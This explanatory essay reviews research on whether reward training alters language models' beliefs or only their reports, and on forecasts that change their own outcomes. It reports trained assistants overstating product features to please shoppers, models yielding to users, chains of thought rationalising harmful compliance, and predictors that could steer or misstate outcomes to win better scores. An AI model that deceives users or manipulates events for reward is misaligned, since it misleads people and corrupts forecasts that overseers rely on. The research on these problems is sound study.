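If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score even when the model is only 1% confident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that the field usually grades its models this way. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. They want test designers to state the penalty and the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to them.

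Some wrong answers originate earlier, in pretraining. A person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, and no pattern in other birthdays helps to predict it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so it probably had no strong belief in any of them.

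The threshold is a rule about what to say, so a model can follow it without changing any belief. A model that is 60% sure of an answer should guess if the test's penalty for wrong answers is low and leave a blank if it is high. Kalai and colleagues also identify an incentive without measuring its effect, since they didn't train two models under different penalties and compare them.

### How often leading models guess

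*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Date of figure (2026) | Hallucination rate |
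|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |

The September figures, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published when GPT-6 Astra came out, are from an older version of the test. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the change from 51% to 59% doesn't show that the newer Astra guesses more.

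A model can have a high rate without having false beliefs. Imagine two models with identical, perfectly calibrated beliefs. Each knows 50 of 100 answers and is 20% sure of its best guess on each of the others. One always guesses, getting 10 more right and 40 wrong, so its rate is 100%. The other leaves all 50 blank, so its rate is 0%. But a model might also guess because it is 80% sure of answers that are right only 20% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the test would have to collect a probability with each answer.

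The firm's figures show that the models' ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answers 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 46, so it must be wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Carbon therefore scores higher than Fable only if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

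Hallucination rates can differ even more between tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model on its own questions.

A model can also signal doubt by hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader using hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones would do little better than chance (0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some questions left out necessary context, such as which person or place they were about. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions but first mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27.

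### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known evidence that reward training affects probabilities comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 points after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the report's two charts of these results to support their argument.

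*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. One had only pretraining, another was also trained to imitate example answers, and the third was trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The study groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

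The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation use a proper scoring rule, while preference training does not. Suppose a model faces many questions of one kind, on which answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time. Let q be the probability with which it produces A. The scoring rule used in pretraining is best satisfied by q = 0.7. A reward of 1 for each correct answer gives an expected reward of:

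0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Expected reward is highest when q, the model's probability of answering A, is 1, so the model should always answer A. Here q describes a choice, and the model can always choose A without being certain that A is correct, just as a gambler can bet on the favourite in every race without thinking that the favourite always wins. Anyone who reads q as the model's belief will therefore think the model is absurdly overconfident.

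Developers usually stop training from going that far by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* treats this as one form of nearly rational choice. With a penalty of strength β, the best new probability satisfies:

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(difference in expected reward / β)

If β is 0.5, the odds rise from about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) to about 5.2, a probability of 0.84. An auditor who knew the reward and the penalty could recover the original 0.7, just as an analyst can correct for an expert's caution about money. Real reward training changes billions of weights at once, so the correction is unlikely to be this simple.

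The wording of a question can affect a model's answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2's pretrained version with the chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback, using several paraphrases of each question. The pretrained model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing. If rewording a question changes the probability a model gives, it is hard to say which value is the model's belief.

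Rewards aren't the only cause of poor calibration. *Trained on Tokens* also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, and on mathematics problems even the pretrained models were poorly calibrated. The proposed reason is that a model can be calibrated only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

Developers can restore some of the calibration lost in training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that calibration falls after preference training but improves significantly with further training designed to restore it, without a loss of performance. This is weak evidence that the original uncertainty had survived, since the extra training might have taught it afresh. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes using rewards to improve calibration, by sampling several answers to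 each question and rewarding both correctness and a pattern of agreement among the answers that matches it. If the method works, a model that gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten should usually be right.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Human raters sometimes preferred a persuasive, agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings could reward agreement. But some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the rewards can't be the whole explanation.

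A model can have good reason to change its mind when a user objects. Suppose it is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, its confidence should fall to:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

When a user disagrees with a model, it should sound less certain but keep its answer. A model that gives way almost every time either believes users are far more reliable than they are or reports something it doesn't believe. Sharma's tests of AI assistants mostly can't distinguish between these explanations.

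Another effect looks more like a change of belief. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes research in which chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it came from the user. A model has no general reason to trust its own answers over a user's, although the source of an answer can be evidence about its quality.

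### A shopping assistant that overstates

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, separated belief from report more directly. They studied an assistant that helps people choose between three products. The shopper wants a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant sees a description of the products, and the researchers controlled what it learned about the feature in the cheapest one. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

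| What the description showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the assistant's description supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. A shopper could learn almost nothing from the trained model's positive claims. Yet more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

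To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Their measure of indifference to the truth was 1 minus the size of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims to shoppers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by 0.285 after training. They concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts but had mostly not become confused about them.

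That is good evidence that the model's report changed, although the multiple-choice answer is also a report. The reward applied to conversations with shoppers, so it had less influence on answers in another format. If developers had also rewarded cheerful multiple-choice answers, this measure of belief might have changed too.

Checking individual claims against beliefs would also miss some of the harm, because assistants can mislead with true statements. For instance, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. After the training, such statements reduced the value of shoppers' choices by nearly twice as much as before.

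### Reasoning towards a trained answer

Many current models write out a chain of thought before answering. If rewards influence that reasoning, a model could talk itself into a conclusion, as people do in motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested this with Llama 3 8B in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending a safe option, a risky one, an immediate payoff or a later one.

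In each of ten training rounds, the researchers generated 16 responses to every question and trained the model on the best and the worst. They then gave it written principles that favoured the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through them. As training progressed, the model increasingly broke the principles and reinterpreted them to justify its trained choice. In one case it argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society by making people angry enough to oppose racism.

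In the most telling comparison, two models faced the same choices between safe and risky options. The model trained to prefer safety justified choosing safety when its principles favoured risk, and the model trained to prefer risk did the reverse. Because the choices were the same, the reward must have produced the difference.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, matching Gemini's score in 27 and coming within one point in 46. The prompts may have encouraged some of the rationalising, because in four of the settings the model being tested had to give its view of the correct answer before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

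This counts against independence if the written reasoning helped produce the choice. If the model had already settled on an answer and the reasoning only justified it, training may have changed only the model's preferences and how it explains them. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs of motivated reasoning in a network's internal activity before and after it writes its chain of thought, which could help settle this. It would be simpler to extend Howe and Carroll's experiment by asking the model, before and after training, how likely a risky option is to pay off. They asked what to recommend, so their results don't show whether the model's probability estimates changed.

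### Changing only the stakes

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families reported. They used 200 cases from 20 datasets, covering subjects such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. They first asked each model for the probability that the student would drop out. In a new conversation, they gave it the same facts, added the costs of a wrong decision, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

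The costs contain no information about the student, so the probability shouldn't change. It changed by much more than the random variation between repeated answers. With that variation removed, the typical shift was 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the model. For removing it, they used:

excess shift = √(measured shift² − expected random shift²)

A shift of 0.2 can turn a 30% chance into 50%, the same error the flood program made when it raised its forecast because the loss was large. But these figures give only the size of the shifts, not their direction, so they don't show that higher stakes made the models more pessimistic. The study also didn't compare the models, which had all been through instruction training, with versions that hadn't. It therefore shows that the models' probabilities depended on the stakes, but not that rewards caused this. The effect was stronger than in the earlier medical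 study of larger models, where stating the costs seemed to leave the probabilities mostly unchanged.

Further training reduced the shifts to between 0.02 and 0.12. The researchers trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before seeing the costs and to choose the action with the lower expected cost. The improvement carried over well to new ways of describing the decision, but the remaining shifts were two to three times as large in subjects left out of the training.

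### Acting on a stated probability

Even if a model's stated probability does not change, its decisions might have no connection to that probability. In the student's case, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so a model should recommend support whenever the probability of dropping out is above about 9%. When the small models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response.

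Larger models do better, but their stated probabilities still leave out some information that the models use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tested four models on four medical tasks, and in all 16 combinations the model's diagnosis revealed more about the patient than its stated probability did. The omission was usually modest. Adding the diagnosis to the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

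The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be graded with a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, this changed the answers by about as much as asking the same question again. That is some support for independence, though a model that misreported consistently would show the same result.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests whether a single degree of belief can explain a model's answers to 16 different requests about the same case, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease or which player is the werewolf in a party game. Some requests ask for probabilities, and others for decisions or bets. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, one inferred degree of belief predicted the answers well. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher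 probability before acting when the researchers described the same decision as a bet.

A belief may belong to a single conversation rather than to the model as a whole. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities came from which chain of thought they happened to write. A reward that favours certain kinds of reasoning could therefore shift the final belief, even if the network's stored knowledge stayed the same.

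### Computing the choice separately

Developers can avoid some of these failures by taking the decision away from the model. *DeLLMa* (2024) has a language model supply the inputs to a decision analysis. The model lists the unknowns that could affect the user's goal, forecasts them from the evidence, and sets utilities to match that goal. The system then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

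The user's goal influences which unknowns the model considers, but the forecasting step needs only the evidence. The system's structure therefore separates forecasting from the goal, even though one network may supply all the numbers. Earlier training on rewards could still affect that network's forecasts.

Models may be less reliable about utilities than about beliefs. In a study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues found that models were poor at describing the utilities that best explained their own choices, and at adopting utilities that users gave them. A system that asks a model to infer what a user wants could therefore use the wrong utilities, even if its calculations are correct.

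A system should also detect when it has no utility to use. The 2026 training study removed one or both costs from some cases and replaced them with irrelevant details. Without extra training or a chance to reason, the six models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. The researchers then trained one copy of each model to check for missing costs and another to make decisions when the costs were complete. The combined system gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models. But the decision-making copy still reports a probability after seeing the costs, so the system separates beliefs from goals less cleanly than DeLLMa does.

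### Looking inside the network

If a model reports something it doesn't believe, its internal activity might reveal the difference. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activity. They give the model statements labelled true or false, record its activity as numbers, and search for a combination of those numbers, called a truthfulness direction, that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the model's activity points towards "false" while it tells a shopper that a phone has a feature, that suggests the model contains information that it isn't reporting.

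*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models' internal representations before and after post-training, the stage that includes learning from preferences. The truthfulness direction was highly similar in both versions, and researchers could transfer it from one to the other. The direction associated with refusing requests differed between them. One would expect these results if post-training mainly changed behaviour and left the network's way of representing truth in place.

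Even if the direction that separates true from false stays similar after training, some of the model's beliefs may have changed. For example, training could move "this phone has the feature" from false to true.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that the labels also bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief. If all the true statements came from encyclopedias, the probe might learn to recognise their style. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that some probes that worked on ordinary statements failed on the same statements with "not" added. A network may also contain information that never affects its answers.

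Researchers can partly answer the last objection by altering the activity along the direction and checking whether the model's answers change, which is how Du tested the transfer. The results are evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but they don't show that it matches a probability. To show that, researchers would need to check that the probe's readings are calibrated, stay the same when only the stakes change, and predict the model's decisions.

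### How far the evidence supports independence

The shopping experiment and Du's comparison are the best evidence that training for rewards can change a model's reports while leaving much of its beliefs intact. The loss of calibration after preference training fits this view, because rewards favor choosing the most likely answer more often than the model's confidence warrants. The strongest models' decisions closely match their stated probabilities, which is encouraging but shows only that the two are consistent. The probabilities may not be independent of the rewards, because a model could base every decision on a forecast that rewards had distorted.

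The clearest evidence against independence is that small models changed their probabilities when only the costs changed. Howe and Carroll's results also suggest that rewards can affect how a model assesses a question as well as its final answer. Neither result shows that reward training changed the probability a model assigns to a factual claim. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after training, on the same evidence, with a measure of belief that the training hadn't targeted.

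Most of the before-and-after comparisons use small open models or GPT-4, because companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best systems. So it is unclear how well the results apply to current leading models, which receive much more reinforcement learning. Developers may be able to recover these models' beliefs with better questions or probes if training has changed only what the models report. If it has changed the beliefs too, those methods won't be enough, and the case for training a predictor without such rewards, as LawZero proposes, is stronger.

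## Whether a forecast that changes its outcome gives the forecaster a goal

A predictor trained without rewards can still affect the world, because people act on its forecasts. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized the idea. In one of its examples, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also covers forecasts that make themselves false, such as a collision alarm that prompts the driver to brake in time.

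A forecast that changes its outcome is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to have beliefs without goals. If several forecasts would each turn out to be accurate, choosing one also means choosing what happens. Whether the forecaster has a goal depends on how that choice is made.

### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that Bank A will fail this month. If the published figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 0.9.

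A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. If f(q) is the true chance of failure once the newspaper has published q, this means:

q = f(q)

Bank A has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.05 and 0.9. A newspaper that always published 0.05 for banks like this would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one that always published 0.9. But their scores would differ, because a correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1.

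Bank B has slightly different depositors. A forecast below 0.3 leads to a true chance of 0.1, and a higher one leads to 0.95.

| Bank | Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A forecaster that picks whichever forecast scores better will publish a 0.05 probability of failure for Bank A, which will probably survive. It will publish 0.95 for Bank B and almost certainly ruin it. The newspaper asked only for accuracy in both cases, but Bank B's failure is more predictable than its survival.

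### What accuracy scores reward

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively optimal forecasts from performatively stable ones. A forecast is optimal if it has the lowest expected error once its own effects are counted. It is stable if no other forecast would better fit the world it has brought about. At Bank A, both 0.05 and 0.9 are stable, but only 0.05 is optimal.

An optimal forecast may not even be honest. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.75, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. But a forecast of 0.83 has an error of only 0.1833, although the true chance is then 0.77. By overstating the chance, the forecaster makes the coin more predictable, and this gains more than the overstatement costs. When the true chance changes smoothly with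 the forecast, the best-scoring report between 0 and 1 satisfies:

report − true chance = slope × (report − ½)

The slope is how much the true chance rises for each unit increase in the forecast, which is 0.2 for the coin.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a smoother bank run in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that the bank is certain to fail scores best, because the true chance of failure is then 0.946 and the expected squared error drops to 0.054. In the paper's 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring reports were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

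Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, some rules can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth. But such a rule must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and no rule achieves this closeness with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate when a forecast influences a yes-or-no event in particular ways.

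Even a rule that made every forecast honest would favour some futures over others. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score for an honest forecast, plotted against its probability, is a bowl-shaped curve. Suppose a designer makes the rule neutral about Bank A by adjusting it until forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 have the same expected score. For Bank B, a forecast of 0.1 then scores less because it falls between those two values, and a forecast of 0.95 scores more because it falls above them. The forecaster therefore gets a higher expected score by making the forecast that ruins Bank B.

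### Whether training rewards steering

These results describe a forecaster that compares the scores of different futures, which ordinary retraining does not do. Engineers publish a forecast, record what happens, fit a new model to those records and repeat. If the newspaper starts by publishing 0.4 for Bank A, 90% of such banks fail, and the retrained model predicts 0.9 from then on. If it starts with 0.2, the model settles at 0.05. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, the result depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which future scores better. The bank may still fail, but training did not reward its failure.

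Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is well behaved and the world reacts only mildly to changes in the model. Strong reactions also make it hard to say how uncertain a forecast is. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies ranges that should contain the truth a stated share of the time. When L, a measure of the feedback's strength, is 1 or more, no amount of data can give a useful guarantee. When L is below 1, the feedback multiplies the data needed by at least 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9.

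Retraining can settle on a poor forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can have an error arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable. Checking calibration would not reveal that a different forecast would have saved the bank. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts which pass a demanding calibration test after publication are stable, and at Bank A both 0.9 and 0.05 are such forecasts.

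Experiments show how easily a change in training can introduce a reward for steering. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked a model to predict two random quantities, both with an average of zero. The right forecast for each was zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often gave the false forecast, because the selection step rewarded copies that had made their later predictions easier.

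Avoiding that kind of selection isn't always enough. In another test, the models played a game against their own past choices, and the researchers set them to count only immediate reward. A standard learning method with no selection step still gave up immediate reward for later benefit in three of five runs. It had picked up on a correlation between its current choice and its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts what users will click. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and which users stayed faster than ordinary training did. Moving each model between copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier effects, mostly solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the more realistic news service.

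Developers now train language models on the outcomes of real events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) has a model make four forecasts of each event, scores them once the outcome is known and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. This can't reward the model for steering events if nobody acts on the forecasts before the events happen. If somebody published one of the four, comparing it with the others would do little to prevent such a reward, because a published forecast of 0.9 for Bank A would tend to bring about the outcome it predicted and so score better than an unpublished forecast of 0.05.

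Extreme forecasts alone don't prove that a model is steering the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained for long enough on outcomes can drift towards 0% or 100%, a likely sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly. An auditor would have to check whether forecasts become more extreme when the model has reason to expect that people will read them.

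### Scoring only unread forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a way to avoid rewarding an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for steering the outcome. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it after the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle receives no score. Since only unread answers count, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the published answer to the reward.

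Suppose Bank A has a 0.1 chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.1, depositors read it and stay calm, and the true chance falls to 0.05. The forecast is slightly wrong but harmless. But if the bank is already shaky and its chance of failing when the newspaper prints nothing is 0.4, the oracle forecasts 0.4, depositors panic, and the chance rises to 0.9. The forecast causes a run even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

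Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same kind of error in a small experiment, in which they trained a network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. If a company would have earned 6 with its prediction unread, the network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once people read it. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after people read it, was 10.5.

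The method also has practical drawbacks. If the system hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only 1% of its forecasts, and the newspaper gets no forecast on those days. The newspaper can't use a second oracle to fill the gap, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids hiding real answers by having the system model a world in which nobody reads them. The newspaper then gets every forecast, but the approach relies on the system modelling that world correctly.

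### Training on a fixed dataset

Bengio and colleagues train Scientist AI on a fixed dataset under their rule of consequence invariance, so training can't directly reward it for ruining Bank B.

This leaves open how the finished forecaster will behave once it has readers. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that a model trained only on history might learn to seek good scores in general, and then steer outcomes when it detects that its forecasts can affect them. A model that searches possible answers for the one with the best expected score could also steer outcomes. Krueger and colleagues likewise call training on past data a potentially brittle protection. LawZero's safety bound addresses this risk, but only if the bound's two unmeasured quantities are small.

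Training on a fixed dataset can also involve feedback. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies language models that generate and select the data for their own later training. The records may be fixed within each round, but the previous model helped choose them.

A fixed dataset also doesn't determine which forecast to publish for Bank A. If the question is "will the bank fail?", the forecaster might give the chance that it fails when nobody reads the answer, one of the two self-consistent chances, or an average that is wrong in every case.

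### Asking what each answer would cause

Fornasiere and colleagues propose a more exact question. Engineers ask the predictor what the probability would be if its answer were q, and repeat this for many values of q. For Bank A, a good predictor gives 0.05 when q is 0.05 or 0.2, and 0.9 when q is 0.4 or 0.9. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between futures.

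The predictor must treat publishing q as an action rather than as evidence about the past. In old newspapers, a forecast of 0.9 may have appeared mostly when a bank was already in trouble. A reader who sees such a forecast should take it as evidence that the bank's accounts were bad, but a predictor asked to suppose that it publishes 0.9 shouldn't, because publishing a forecast doesn't change last year's accounts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to change only its beliefs about the future when it supposes an answer.

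Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the predictor evaluates these suppositions accurately is an open problem. Past records contain few examples of people reacting to this particular system. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, artificial situations in which forecasts can affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, but depositors might react differently when their savings are at stake.

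Mistakes about how people react to a forecast can be hard to discover. Suppose depositors panic at any figure above 0.3, but the predictor believes the threshold is 0.03. It then expects a forecast of 0.05 to cause a run, so 0.9 looks like the only self-consistent answer. The newspaper publishes 0.9, the bank fails, and the record appears to confirm the forecast.

A predictor might also make such a mistake on purpose if engineers score it on what happens. At Bank B, it could falsely claim that a low forecast would lead to a 0.99 chance of failure. The newspaper would then publish 0.95, the predictor would earn the better score, and nobody would test the claim. Hudson studies this incentive in the more general case where people choose an action after hearing the predicted result of each option.

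Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. If both are honest about the published forecast, a more predictable future gives neither an advantage. If one claims 0.99 for the low forecast, the other can honestly say 0.1. The newspaper follows the more hopeful prediction, and the honest predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.09, against 0.88 for the other. The proof makes the strong assumption that all the predictors know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, models that Hudson trained this way didn't learn to manipulate even when the environment encouraged it. The method also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than removing the incentive alone.

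Scientist AI's training doesn't create that incentive, but the design still needs the answers to be right.

### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

Even if training never rewards steering and the predictor answers every question correctly, the newspaper still has to print one number. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold's audited code, and allow a rule that prefers the answer with the lower chance of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the option of picking the forecast that commits least about the future, so that the choice doesn't depend on its consequences.

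| Rule for choosing | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Least commitment about the future | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lowest chance of failure | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Retraining that starts from 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Picking the least committed forecast is meant only to be neutral, but it causes a run at Bank A. Only the rule based on what people want protects both banks. That rule is a goal, but it belongs to the people who wrote it, and they can change it without retraining the predictor.

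Some events have no self-consistent forecast. If the forecast chance that Bank C will fail is below 0.3, regulators ignore it and the true chance is 0.6. If the forecast is 0.3 or above, they lend the bank money and the chance falls to 0.05. With retraining, the forecast would alternate between 0.6 and 0.05 forever. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scaffold publish 0.3, the forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch with the resulting chance. That overstates the chance by 0.25, but it gets regulators to lend the bank money. *Counterfactual Planning* argues that people who ask about future risks usually want forecasts that prevent what they predict.

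Another option is to vary the forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to mixtures of models. Suppose the newspaper covers 11 banks like Bank C and publishes a figure just under 0.3 for five of them and exactly 0.3 for the other six. About 30% of the 11 will fail, so the forecasts look calibrated as a group. But the true chance of failure is 0.6 for each of the five and 0.05 for each of the six, so depositors at the five face about twice the published risk.

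Withholding the forecast is also a choice between outcomes. If Bank A has a 0.1 chance of failing when no forecast appears and a 0.05 chance when the published forecast is 0.05, withholding it doubles the chance of failure.
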